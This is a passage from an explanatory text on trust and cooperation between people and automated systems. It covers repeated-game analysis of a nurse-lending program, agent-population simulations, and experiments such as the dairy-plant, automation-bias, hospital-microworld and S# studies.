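This is another prisoner's dilemma, so withholding is the best choice on any single day. The payoff is highest for withholding from someone who lends (the temptation, T = 5), followed by mutual lending (the reward, R = 3), mutual withholding (P = 1), and lending to someone who withholds (S = 0).

Now let δ be the probability, after each day, that the arrangement continues for another day. The program follows a rule of permanent retaliation. It lends until the coordinator withholds once, and then it withholds for ever. If she always lends, her expected total is

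3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

If she withholds today, she gets 5. The program will never lend again, so her best response is to withhold from then on and collect 1 a day:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Lending is at least as good when

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ 0.5. For other payoffs, the condition is δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The coordinator gains 2 points on the day she first withholds and loses 2 on every later day. At δ = 0.5 she expects one later day, so the gain and the loss are equal. At δ = 0.9 she expects 30 points from lending and 14 from withholding. At δ = 0.3 she expects 4.3 from lending and 5.4 from withholding. A permanent coordinator therefore has a reason to lend that a temporary one may not have, even if both have the same opinion of the program.

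A fixed end date changes the result. Two calculating parties who know that the arrangement ends on Friday will both withhold on Friday. Lending on Thursday then can't change what happens on Friday, so they withhold on Thursday too, and by the same reasoning on every earlier day. Against a program that is certain to follow its rule, the coordinator would still lend through Thursday, because withholding only on Friday earns her 3 + 5 = 8 points over the last two days, while withholding on both days earns her 5 + 1 = 6.

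### Why always lending fails

If the program always lends, the length of the relationship no longer matters. The coordinator gets 5 points a day by withholding and 3 by lending, whatever the value of δ. If she withholds, the neighbouring hospital gets nothing and the joint total falls from 6 points a day to 5. A busy coordinator could do this without malice if she came to treat the neighbour's nurses as her own reserve.

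A reciprocating program is harder to exploit. Under tit for tat, it lends on the first day and afterwards does what the coordinator did the day before. Withholding every day then earns her exactly what it earns under permanent retaliation, so it stops paying at δ = 0.5. But she can also withhold one day and lend the next, which earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or 5 / (1 − δ²) in total. Always lending is at least as good as this when

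3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 / (1 − δ²)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 2/3. Tit for tat punishes more mildly than permanent retaliation, so it needs a longer expected future. At δ = 0.6, alternating earns about 7.8 points and always lending earns 7.5.

Permanent retaliation has a serious drawback if messages go missing. If each day brings a 1% chance that the program wrongly records a refusal, cooperation lasts 100 days on average, however willing both hospitals are. Designers can build in some forgiveness. Suppose that after a refusal the program still lends with probability g. A coordinator who withholds once and then resumes lending gains 2 points immediately and loses 3 the next day with probability 1 − g. Always lending remains her best choice if

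3δ(1 − g) ≥ 2

At δ = 0.9, the program can overlook about a quarter of her refusals before withholding starts to pay.

These calculations assume that both sides know what counts as a refusal. On a real ward, the coordinator may turn down a request because she has no nurse to spare, and a program that cannot distinguish this from selfishness will punish her for it.

### When a fault looks like selfishness

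Automation that acts on an operator's behalf can make her look selfish. If one company's ordering program malfunctions and leaves its partner short of supplies, the partner may think the company deliberately took more than its share. Lee and Seppelt warn that supply chains are prone to vicious cycles, in which each side's response worsens the conflict. Their example, which may not have involved automation, is the alliance between the retailer Office Max and the logistics company Ryder. Office Max sued Ryder for $21.4 million, and Ryder then sued for $75 million.

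Gao, Lee and Zhang used a 2006 simulation, which Lee and Seppelt summarise, to study the role that automation might play. They simulated a supply chain with two manufacturers and one retailer, along with its operators, who made choices according to decision field theory, as in Gao and Lee's model of reliance. The researchers varied what the operators knew about each other's automation.

Sharing information about how well the automation was performing led the simulated operators to rely on it more appropriately, so they competed by accident less often. Sharing information about whether each operator was relying on automation led them to interpret one another's behaviour more charitably and trust one another more, so they stayed willing to cooperate even if the other side occasionally competed. When the operators had both kinds of information, the two improvements added together.

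In repeated-game terms, the shared information helps each side tell a fault from a refusal, so it can forgive faults without inviting exploitation. But simulated operators can interpret a partner's behaviour only in the ways their programmers allow. A real manager might blame the software for a shortage she caused deliberately, and a partner who had learned to excuse automation faults would be easier to fool. Lee and Seppelt call the study preliminary and say the result needs to be tested with human participants.

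### Trust as a relationship

Chiou and Lee argue that most research on trust in automation treats the operator as an information processor with limited capacity, so designers try to give operators the right information at the right time. Their relational account accepts that this matters but treats the human and machine together as the smallest unit worth studying. Trust then depends on their situation, the signals they exchange, the order of their moves and the strategy each follows. For example, two coordinators with identical screens may trust the same program differently because it refused a request from one of them on an especially difficult day.

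Chiou and Lee point out that too much information can tire people, who may then hand both the work and their feeling of responsibility for it to the machine.

They propose that designers aim for responsivity, which they define as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations within a specific goal environment. They divide it into five criteria, which a nurse-lending program might meet as follows:

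- Ability: it has current staffing data and enough time to answer, and it warns the coordinator early if it cannot.
- Human-centred: it notices that she has missed a request and reminds her.
- Collaboration: it makes clear who will arrange the nurse's transport, and takes the initiative when that is appropriate.
- Contextualisation: it recognises that the flood has changed what a loan involves.
- Prioritisation: it puts treating patients across both hospitals above the local goals of either one.

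A fast program is not necessarily a responsive one, since an instant reply may interrupt the coordinator in the middle of something more urgent.

The criteria are an early proposal. The project's own experts listed 15 issues known to arise between people and machines at work, and grouped them under the five headings. A literature search then returned 2,981 titles, and the team chose 315 for full review. Chiou and Lee report substantial support for every criterion and no gaps so far. However, they searched with terms such as "adaptability" and "trust", which are more likely to turn up support for the criteria than to reveal a missing one. They planned to turn the criteria into a scoring rubric and test it with human participants.

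Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida start from the work itself. IHMC (2017) defines interdependence as the complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage dependencies in a joint activity. Some dependencies are required, as when the coordinator has three nurses and cannot treat a fourth patient unless she borrows another. Others are opportunistic, such as a warning that a coach has crashed near the other hospital, which she could manage without but would manage better with.

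To analyse a job in this way, a designer asks who could perform each task, who could help, and what they would need from each other. The answers become requirements for observability, predictability and directability. To borrow a nurse, the coordinator needs to see whether the other hospital has one free, predict when it will want her back, and be able to ask for a change if the afternoon goes badly. The program needs the same from the coordinator. These requirements are more specific than an instruction to build a trustworthy partner, so engineers can check them, for example by confirming that the screen shows the nurse's return time.

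### Simulations of mixed populations

In the repeated game, the same two parties keep meeting. Drivers at a junction may never meet again, and some researchers have simulated large populations to study how machines might affect cooperation in such encounters. In these simulations, strategies that earn more become more common. The "human" players are also simulated.

*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) simulated 1,024 players in groups of five. Each player could put 1 point into the group's pot, which was multiplied by r and then split equally among all five. A contributor gets back r/5 points from her own contribution, so she does better by keeping the point whenever r is below 5.

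Hintze and Adami replaced some of each player's neighbours with machine agents. Agents that always contributed left the threshold at 5, because they enriched contributors and free riders alike. When players could set the agents' behaviour, they evolved to make the agents contribute, but their own threshold did not move. Only agents that copied the player changed it, to

r ≥ (k + 1) / (ρk + 1)

where k is the number of neighbours and ρ the share of them that are agents. If two of four neighbours are agents, a player who contributes brings in two further points. The pot grows by 3r and her share by 3r/5, so contributing pays once r exceeds 5/3.

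The agents in this simulation copied perfectly, and no player's score included what the agents spent. Michigan State University's press release, *Can AI make society less selfish?*, said that AI agents "override natural human greed", but the study had no human participants.

The effect of unconditional cooperators also depends on the game. *Facilitating Cooperation in Human-Agent Hybrid Populations through Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compares the prisoner's dilemma with the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. In a stag hunt, cooperating is worthwhile only if the other side is likely to cooperate too. In a snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind the same drift. Each would most like the other to dig, but would rather dig alone than stay there.

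When the simulated people learned only from one another, everyone ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, with or without agents. In the stag hunt with Guo and colleagues' payoffs, 50 always-cooperating agents for every 100 people were enough to bring everyone to cooperate. In the snowdrift game, 40 agents that never cooperated had the same effect, because people who kept meeting them had to clear the snow themselves. With 250 agents that always cooperated, none of the people cooperated. When people could also imitate the agents and did not always copy whoever earned more, cooperative agents increased cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma. The case against a machine that always helps therefore depends partly on how people learn.

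Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems to steer cooperation*, placed bots at random in a network where each member had four neighbours. Neutral bots had no effect on their neighbours' payoffs, while reciprocating bots rewarded cooperation and punished defection, as tit for tat does. By their formula, with the payoffs they simulated, the minimum share of bots needed to favour cooperation is about 5% if the bots reciprocate and 17% if they are neutral. At a share of 40%, the formula gives long-run cooperation of about 78% with reciprocating bots and 55% with neutral ones.

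Cooperation peaked when bots made up roughly 40% to 50% of the network, and declined above that. Neutral bots help at first by separating cooperators from defectors who would exploit them. Too many bots of either kind also separate cooperators from one another and from defectors who might have copied them. In their main analysis, Fu and colleagues assume that payoffs influence imitation only weakly, and they acknowledge that real people may change their behaviour differently.

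### Tool or teammate?

One objection is that a machine has no stake of its own. When the program lends and the coordinator withholds, the program scores 0, but the neighbouring hospital's patients and staff bear the loss. The program's "retaliation" is a policy of the hospital that runs it, and calling it a partner's decision obscures the people who chose that policy.

The calculations still hold despite this objection. The thresholds of 0.5 and 2/3 depend on the coordinator's payoffs and the program's rule, not on whether the program minds losing. A fixed rule even makes the threat more credible, because the program will keep retaliating when doing so lowers its own score. But the objection does reveal a harm that the point scores leave out. If the program withholds a nurse because of yesterday's refusal, patients who had nothing to do with the refusal have to wait. An organisation that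 owns both hospitals would do better to write a rule for loans, or put one person in charge, than to let its own departments punish each other. Reciprocity makes more sense between separate owners. Experiments are needed to find out whether people exploit a machine more readily because it cannot suffer.

Some researchers also criticize the word "teammate". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that designers should build powerful tools that people control, not imitations of human colleagues, and that a system can be highly automated and still give people a high level of control. A digital camera, for example, sets its own focus and exposure, while the photographer decides what to photograph and when. Operators who expect a program to notice their mistakes and accept some of the blame, as a human teammate might, may check less. Lee and Seppelt also warn that people who think of automation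 as a human collaborator may badly misunderstand it, and that people can trust polite software more than its capabilities justify.

Researchers who use the language of teams often ask for features that a good tool would have anyway. *How to make automated systems team players* calls for observability and directability, and also reports that many systems perform adequately only because people make up for machines that communicate poorly. Designers can meet both requirements while calling the system a tool, a word less likely to mislead operators than "teammate".

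There is still disagreement about whether a machine should refuse its operator. Chiou and Lee's prioritisation criterion implies that it should sometimes act against the operator's local goal for the sake of a shared one. A microwave oven does this in a limited way when it will not run with its door open, but its designers settled that case in advance. A program that judges for itself what the shared goal requires could refuse in cases that nobody has considered.

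The argument for human command is strongest where errors are severe. Advocates of meaningful human control, an idea that became prominent in debates about autonomous weapons, want people to direct what autonomous systems do and answer for it. Chiou and Lee describe one of its mechanisms, tracking, as keeping a system's actions in line with human moral reasoning. The repeated game provides another reason for command. Retaliation and forgiveness work only if there is a next round, and a later round cannot undo an action that kills a patient or destroys a plant.

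Chiou and Lee reply that tracking and tracing do not fully deal with what happens from moment to moment, and that responsivity could make control more meaningful. They had not yet shown this in a trial. A simpler reply, based on the conditions for control, is that an operator who cannot observe the system, understand it or act in time does not control it, even if the rules give her the final word. Those rules may do little more than determine who takes the blame.

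Control and cooperation can also apply to different decisions. The hospitals could let the coordinator and the program negotiate loans, while giving a named person at each hospital the power to suspend the arrangement. That person would need to recognise when the arrangement was failing and be able to run the ward without it, but would not have to judge every loan. Lee and Seppelt note that skills can fade when automation takes over a task. Someone who has not drawn up a roster by hand for three years may be unable to do the program's work, even if they have the authority to switch it off.

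## Experiments on trust and reliance

Between 1992 and 1996, Bonnie Muir, Neville Moray and John Lee published the best-known laboratory experiments on when operators take over from a system and when they leave it running. Volunteers ran a simulated dairy plant, rated how much they trusted its automatic controls, and chose between those controls and manual operation. Trust predicted reliance in these experiments, but in later ones people followed an aid they had underrated, or said they relied on advice when their decisions did not show it.

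### The pasteurisation plant

The operator's job was to pasteurise as much raw milk as possible. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant to repeat one of the experiments. In her version, a pump moves milk from a vat to a heater, and a valve then sorts it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 °C counts as pasteurised, hotter milk goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the vat. The operator sets the heating by hand. She can also set the pump's speed by hand or switch the pump to automatic, so that the program matches its speed to the incoming flow. If the vat runs empty, the plant shuts down.

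The experimenter can give the pump a fault. A working pump delivers the flow the operator requests. A pump with a constant error delivers 10% more, and one with a variable error deviates randomly from the requested flow. The display of the pump's speed can have the same two kinds of error. An operator can learn to correct for a constant error, since she gets 110 litres by requesting 100, but not for a variable one.

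Muir and Moray reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) that operators' trust in the automation correlated strongly with their use of it. Operators preferred to do the work by hand when they distrusted the automation, and they monitored it less when they trusted it more. Trust grew with experience if the pump worked properly or had a constant error, but not if the error was random.

John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tracked such ratings over time in four experiments. In the first, a fault lowered trust gradually over several trials, whether the fault was brief or lasting. In Lee and Moray's 1992 paper, trust was lowest soon after a fault appeared, then partly recovered even while the fault continued. Operators may have been learning to manage a plant they now knew was imperfect.

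Trust recovers more fully in some other settings. Kraus and colleagues (2019), whose experiment Jieun Lee summarises, studied drivers in a car that occasionally asked them to take over. Each request briefly lowered their trust, which then continued to rise as they drove without further errors.

John Lee's second experiment also measured self-confidence. He used a time-series model to allow for changes in the ratings from trial to trial. Trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing bias for or against automation together accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how operators used the plant's three automatic controllers. The third experiment found a similar result with different faults, and the biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation. In the fourth, operators more often checked the controllers they distrusted.

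Lee and Moray (1994) found that people often forgo automation when their confidence in doing the task themselves exceeds their trust in the automation, according to the summary in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, Rovira and colleagues, 2016). Gao and Lee later used the same comparison in their equations, as trust minus self-confidence.

These results are weaker evidence about trust than they appear from the percentages. The percentages are for the whole model, including the biases, and an operator who always works by hand is easy to predict without knowing anything about her trust. A fault also lowers trust and makes the automation less useful at the same time. An operator may switch to manual control and lower her trust rating because milk is going to waste, so the two could be highly correlated even if the rating had no influence on the switch.

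### A replication with nine operators

Jieun Lee recruited 12 male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan and excluded three who let the vat run empty. The other nine each completed 36 runs, four under every combination of pump and display error, and rated their trust after each run. Across the 324 ratings, trust correlated at 0.31 with the share of time the pump spent on automatic, which accounts for about 10% of the variance.

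Even this correlation cannot show that an operator switches the pump to automatic control when her trust rises. Three of the nine operators used only manual control and three used only automatic control. The group average was 63.9% of the time on automatic, so the remaining three must have averaged about 92%. In effect, the correlation compares three operators who worked by hand with six who used automatic control all or most of the time.

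The faults had little effect on trust. Average ratings stayed between about 73 and 85 out of 100 in all nine conditions, and the only overall effect came from random errors in the display, which lowered trust from 83 to 75. In interviews, nine of the 12 students said they noticed that something was wrong, but they could not distinguish a faulty pump from a faulty display. The errors may have been too small to test how people react to faults.

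Muir and Moray's operators left the pump on automatic only 11.67% of the time. Jieun Lee suggests two reasons why her participants used automatic control more. People may have become used to automation in the intervening decades, and her participants may have found manual control difficult and lost confidence in it. Some told her they chose automatic control because they expected a better score. The second explanation could be true even if her participants trusted the pump no more than the earlier operators did.

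Jieun Lee disagrees with the original study mainly about the beliefs behind trust. Muir and Moray had expected trust in a new machine to rest first on its predictability, then on its dependability and finally on faith that it would cope with future situations. They found the reverse order. In Lee's data, dependability was the best predictor of trust at every stage. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the published version of her experiment as a failed replication. The failure concerns the order of these beliefs, but both studies found that people who trusted the pump more used it more.

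### Measuring trust

The wording of the questionnaire may explain part of the dependability result. Jieun Lee measured dependability by asking how far operators could count on the pump to do its job, and trust by asking how far they trusted the pump. Many people would take these as the same question, so answers to one unsurprisingly accounted for 86% to 92% of the variance in answers to the other. To measure faith, she asked whether the pump would cope with other conditions in the future, which operators could only guess.

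Ratings of the pump's competence also overlapped with ratings of its "responsibility" (whether it did the task it was designed for), with a correlation of 0.79 overall and 0.97 in one condition. A statistical model cannot reliably separate the effects of two ratings that are so closely correlated, especially with only nine respondents. Testing theories that divide trust into several components requires questions that people answer differently for different components.

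*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) criticises studies that measure trust only once, because two people can give the same rating while one is gaining trust and the other is losing it. Trust tends to rise after the automation succeeds and fall after it fails, so a questionnaire given after a failure will usually produce a lower rating than one given an hour earlier. Repeated ratings show the change, but they interrupt the work and may make participants think about trust more than they otherwise would.

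Measures of behaviour avoid these problems. An experimenter can record how long a controller stays on, or how often people accept advice or look at a gauge. But workload, habit and the effort of switching also affect all of these measures. Counting how often people accept advice also doesn't show whether the advice was right.

Suppose a system gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right. One operator accepts 70 at random, of which about 56 are right and 14 are wrong. Another also accepts 70, but 68 of hers are right and 2 are wrong. Both rely on the system 70% of the time. If each reverses the recommendations she rejects, the first gives about 62 correct answers and the second gives 86. An experimenter has to know which recommendations were wrong to see this difference, and the simplest way is to insert the errors deliberately.

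### An aid that people underrated and followed

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates. The participants did simulated cockpit tasks on one screen. The most demanding was using a joystick to keep a moving target lined up. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone.

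Forty of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenter warned them that the aid might miss events or give faulty advice, and said that all the other instruments were always accurate. The other 40 did the same tasks without the aid.

Over eight trials with 100 events, the aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong directives on another six, so it was right on 88. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Participants with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the correct information was on the same screen. Of the 39 whose data Skitka analysed, 18 followed at least five wrong directives and only one followed none.

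They still did better overall. The table breaks down the average scores, and the entries for the 12 faulty events follow from the error counts and the totals.

| | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Noticed, of 6 unannounced events | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Correct on the 6 events with wrong directives | 2.08 | about 6 (no directives) |
| Total out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

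With the aid, participants gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where the aid was faulty. They therefore did better with the aid if all mistakes were equally serious, but worse if a mistake on a faulty event did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as one on an ordinary event. In a cockpit, the events that the automation fails to recognise could well be the more dangerous ones.

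Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as noticing it, even if the participant pressed the wrong button, but counted only correct responses to ordinary events. This may partly explain why people without the aid noticed 97% of the unannounced events but scored only 82% on the ordinary ones. It does not explain the gap between the two groups on the unannounced events, because the same rule applied to both groups.

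After the trials, participants estimated that the aid had announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its directives had been correct. The true figure was 94% for both. Although participants underestimated the aid's reliability, they still followed it when it was wrong.

Even if these estimates were accurate, a participant busy with a joystick had reason to act on the aid's directives. Participants without the aid were right on 82% of ordinary events, so an aid that was right four times in five would have been about as good as a person working alone. A participant could also give a low estimate of how often the aid was right without expecting any particular directive to be wrong.

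This cannot be the whole explanation, because participants could have caught each wrong directive by glancing at the gauge. Some apparently felt that checking was no longer their job. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" followed more wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). But they answered these questions afterwards, so some may have been explaining what they had already done. In Skitka's next study, having a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error.

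It is less clear how each participant's estimate related to their own errors. Skitka writes that the people who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the printed correlations imply the opposite. People who thought that more of the directives were wrong followed fewer wrong ones (−0.44). If the printed signs are correct, doubt went with caution, as one would expect, and only the group averages look paradoxical. Even then, the caution may have caused the doubt, since a participant who caught five wrong directives knew of five failures, while one who obeyed all six may not have known of any.

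### What people report and what they do

*The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) describes experiments on AI advice for the US National Intelligence University, in which experienced professionals received recommendations with more or less explanation. Those who got fuller explanations reported relying on the advice more, but their decisions showed no increase in reliance. Their decisions were still more accurate.

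Accuracy can improve while reliance stays the same if people become more selective, like the second operator in the example of 100 recommendations. An explanation can help someone reject a bad recommendation as well as accept a good one. Hood would have concluded that explanations increase reliance if he had only asked participants how much they relied on the system, and he might have concluded that explanations have no effect if he had only counted acceptances.

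The professionals were also more accurate when they could choose how much explanation to receive, whichever level they chose, and they disliked the system less. People who did not consider themselves experts instead accepted more recommendations when the format changed each time, and their answers in a later survey suggested that they did so deliberately. Changing the format does not make advice more reliable, so acceptance rates would again be a poor guide to the system's quality.

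In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Ching Guo (2026) examined trust after a teammate's mistake. Participants built figures out of blocks with guidance from a teammate, who was either a humanlike robot or a person working for the experimenter. In the second round, the teammate's instructions led to the wrong figure. The teammate then apologised, explained the mistake and promised to do better. Participants filled in trust questionnaires at the start, after the mistake and after the apology.

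Guo had predicted that a robot's mistake would damage trust more than a human's, because people are thought to expect near-perfect performance from machines. Trust in the robot started lower than trust in the human, but it fell less and then returned to its starting level. Trust in the human did not fully recover. Trust in the robot may have fallen less because participants had less of it to lose.

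Participants' beliefs and intentions changed differently, which an overall score would have hidden. After the apology, participants saw the robot as more benevolent than they had at the start, which brought it closer to the human teammate, but the gap in willingness to rely on the two teammates widened again. People can apparently think better of a robot after an apology and still be more willing to depend on a person. Participants also reported their willingness in a questionnaire, so Guo's result distinguishes two kinds of stated attitude but does not show whether participants would have acted differently.

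Similar trust ratings may also lead to different behaviour with people and with machines. In the first of two simulated process-control experiments, *The dynamics of trust* found that trust and delegation were related in the same general way for human and automated partners, but less strongly for human ones. The same rise in trust may therefore change how much an operator delegates to an automated controller more than how much she delegates to a colleague.

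### Checking an AI system's figures

In the experiments so far, people mostly rated a system while or after using it, so their behaviour could have affected their ratings. *Bias in the Loop*, in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, partly avoids this problem. Some of its 2,784 participants completed a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation a week before the task. In the task, all participants looked at tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and checked values that an AI system had extracted, accepting each value or flagging it as wrong.

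The experimenters varied three things. The AI's suggestions in the first three tables were either all correct or all contained errors. Some participants only had to flag an error, while others also had to type in the correct value. Some could earn a bonus for accuracy.

Having to type the correct value led participants to make fewer corrections and accept more wrong suggestions. The AI itself had not changed, so trust in it is unlikely to explain the difference. An employer who looked only at acceptance rates might conclude that staff trusted the system, when the form had made disagreement more work. Letting reviewers flag an error with one click and leave the correction for later would remove this obstacle.

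Attitudes towards AI were the strongest predictor of performance. Sceptical participants detected more errors and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. The survey came before the task, so the task could not have shaped the answers. But the experimenters could not assign scepticism at random, and sceptics may also have been more careful or better at reading tables. Their advantage presumably also depends on how often the AI is wrong. With a system that almost never errs, a reviewer who doubts everything could lose accuracy by flagging correct values.

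This result agrees with John Lee's finding that operators' general attitudes to automation matched their biases in using it. The result for early errors is harder to reconcile with the plant experiments. Participants who saw three faulty tables at the start performed about as well as those who saw three correct ones, although earlier research suggests that initial failures make people more cautious. A dairy operator sees the milk go to waste, but someone who accepts a wrong emissions figure may never notice the mistake and so have no reason to lose trust.

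### Low stakes and frequent failures

Mistakes in a laboratory, such as letting milk burn or failing to announce that an imaginary aircraft has passed a marker, have no serious consequences. Jieun Lee notes that her participants knew they were safe and faced no penalty or bonus for their performance. It is hard to say which way this distorts the results. Operators with more at stake might check the system more carefully, but they might also follow it more readily if they expected to be blamed for overruling it.

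The bonus in *Bias in the Loop* made no meaningful difference to accuracy, which suggests that small rewards do not make a laboratory task realistic. The prospect of injuring someone might still make a difference. Jieun Lee, who also ran an experiment in a driving simulator, concluded from her work as a whole that people respond more to whether a failure poses a critical risk than to the type of failure. If so, harmless faults in a dairy simulation are a poor guide to how trust falls after a dangerous fault.

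Failures are also much more frequent in experiments than in many workplaces. Skitka's participants spent about 67 minutes on the main task, and the aid failed 12 times, or roughly once every five and a half minutes. If it had failed once in 10,000 events, each participant would have had to work about 111 hours at the same pace to encounter one failure. Experimenters therefore make systems fail more often than a company would tolerate. Participants who have just seen several failures may be more alert than an operator who has seen none for a year, so their error rates cannot simply be applied to that operator.

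An hour in a laboratory also cannot reproduce experience. The students in Jieun Lee's experiment needed at least eight training sessions before they were ready for the main experiment, and some still chose automatic control because they found the manual task hard. An operator with ten years in a dairy would probably have more confidence in her own skill. If the choice depends on trust minus self-confidence, she could trust the automatic control as much as the students did and still run the pump by hand.

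## Experiments on cooperation

In experiments on cooperation, neither the person nor the machine can overrule the other, unlike in the dairy plant, where operators could take over the pump whenever they liked. The result depends on what both of them do. The experiments used two kinds of task, the hospital microworld and short economic games played for money. In most of them, people cooperated more with a machine that cooperated or could exchange messages with them. None of the experiments tested whether cooperation works better than giving the person control.

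### Two hospitals with opposite rushes

Chiou and John Lee published the first experiments with the hospital microworld in *Cooperation in Human-Agent Systems to Support Resilience* (2016), and Chiou's dissertation describes them in more detail. Each trial lasted eight minutes, and treating a patient took one minute. The arrival rate changed every 96 seconds, with eight patients arriving in a fast interval, five in a medium one and two in a slow one. When the participant's hospital had its fast interval, the program's hospital had its slow one, and vice versa. The obvious solution was for the quiet hospital to lend staff to the busy one and get them back later.

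Participants saw how many patients were in their own waiting room, which held six, but only a green, yellow or red signal for the program's. They could ask for a nurse, doctor or surgeon at any time. A request from the program blocked their controls until they answered it. Chiou told them to treat as many patients as possible. She left them to decide whether that included helping the other hospital, but a chart after each trial showed the combined total.

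Each participant worked with two versions of the program. Both lent fewer staff as their own waiting rooms filled up, but one consistently lent more than the other.

| Patients in the program's waiting room | Requests granted by the more cooperative version | Requests granted by the less cooperative version |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3–4 | 75% | 25% |
| 5–6 | 50% | 0% |

The less cooperative version also asked for staff whenever it was short, without checking whether the participant had any to spare.

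In the first experiment, 36 participants had a quiet period and then a rush. Counting only requests for staff they had, they granted 36% of the more cooperative version's requests and 23% of the less cooperative version's. The two hospitals together treated slightly more patients with the more cooperative version. The less cooperative version treated more patients at its own hospital than the more cooperative one did, but participants lost more patients at theirs than the program gained.

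Chiou concludes that participants reciprocated the program's behaviour, but some of the difference between the versions could have arisen without reciprocity. The less cooperative version asked more often, and a participant willing to lend one nurse will grant half the requests if the program asks twice but only a quarter if it asks four times. Participants also granted fewer of this version's requests in total, which frequent asking can't explain. But it lent fewer staff, so participants had fewer borrowed staff to give back. Chiou acknowledges that the results are hard to interpret because each side's choices affected what the other could do next.

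Participants made more requests to the less cooperative version than to the generous one, so they did not take advantage of the generous version by asking it for more. They gave the generous version about 19% fewer staff than they received from it. This looks like mild exploitation, but their rush came late in the trial, so they may still have been using the borrowed staff when time ran out. Another 36 participants, who had the rush first, gave over a third more staff than they received, whichever version they worked with.

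The second experiment tested how the pair coped with an early rush of patients at the participant's hospital. Participants asked for help too late, with requests peaking towards the end of the rush, after a queue had built up. They were still holding on to staff when the rush at the program's hospital began. Chiou attributes this to cognitive tunnelling, in which people under pressure narrow their attention to the task in front of them. The rush had little effect on participants' willingness to lend staff when the program requested them. The two hospitals again treated more patients with the more cooperative version of the program, but participants who forgot to ask for help got limited benefit from it.

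Li, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Reciprocity and Its Neurological Correlates in Human-Agent Cooperation*, ran a hospital microworld with 30 participants in China. They too found that people shared more and performed better with a more cooperative program. They also measured activity in the front of the brain and concluded that cooperating may take unnecessary mental effort in some situations.

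### Giving without being asked

If people in a rush forget to ask for help, the other side could be allowed to offer it. *Negotiated and reciprocal exchange structures in human-agent cooperation* (Chiou, Lee and Su, 2019) examined two ways of sharing staff. In negotiated exchange, one side asks and the other agrees or refuses, as in the 2016 experiments. In reciprocal exchange, neither side can ask for staff, but each can give them, and the receiver has to accept.

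Chiou's dissertation reports on 50 participants who used reciprocal exchange and had their rush first. Together with the program, they treated an average of 35.97 patients per trial, compared with 32.61 in the matching trials of the negotiated version. They also gave more staff, and at better times.

Chiou accepts that she can't attribute the whole 10% improvement to the reciprocal exchange of staff. She compared separate experiments instead of assigning participants at random to the two arrangements, and between experiments she also changed the screen and cut the program's pause before a decision from eight seconds to four. A faster program can treat more patients under any rule for sharing staff.

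Under reciprocal exchange, the more cooperative program no longer produced a better joint result. It sent the type of staff the participant had run out of, while the less cooperative program sent anyone who was free. Both sent about the same number. Participants gave the less cooperative program 13% to 18% more staff than they received from it, compared with 5% to 6% more for the more cooperative one. They often gave staff away during their own rush, when they should have kept them.

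A participant and a program can reciprocate without cooperating, because returning a favour helps only if the other side can use what it gets and the giver can spare it. For example, the program might send a surgeon to a participant who needs a nurse. If she sends the surgeon back and the program then sends a doctor she can't use either, a count of the staff sent would make both sides look generous, even though no extra patients were treated.

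One participant called it "a burden needing to deal with someone else when you can't communicate". Another put her own patients first even when the other hospital's signal was red, because she was not sure the program was competent to use her staff properly. People may therefore need evidence that a program can run its own hospital before they will lend it staff, but the experiment did not vary competence and generosity separately.

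### Hiding and revealing the machine

Participants in the hospital studies knew that a program ran the other hospital, and no group worked with a human scheduler. The studies therefore can't show whether people would have treated a person differently. Economic games suit this question better because an experimenter can keep the payoffs the same and change only the partner, or what participants believe about the partner.

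Crandall, Oudah and colleagues developed S# (pronounced "S sharp"), a program for playing repeated games (*Cooperating with Machines*, 2017 preprint; published in *Nature Communications*, 2018). Before a game starts, S# computes a set of possible strategies. It estimates what each could earn and sets aside those that fall short of its current target. Among the rest, it favours strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal. It follows the one it picks for several rounds, then adjusts its target based on what it earned. S# can also send messages from a fixed list, such as threats, praise and proposals. These messages describe the strategy it is following, so it usually does what it has announced.

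In the final study, 66 volunteers played three repeated games, including a prisoner's dilemma, and were not told whether their partner was a person or the algorithm S#. Without messages, people seldom established lasting cooperation with either kind of partner. When players could send messages, the rate of mutual cooperation doubled, both between two people and between a person and S#. Many participants could not tell whether they were playing with a person or S#.

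Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did. Some people abandoned cooperation after it was working, which almost always lowered their earnings, and many broke promises. Crandall and colleagues estimated that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had continued to cooperate and kept their word. The researchers measured how often both sides cooperated, so the improvement was not just a gain for the machine.

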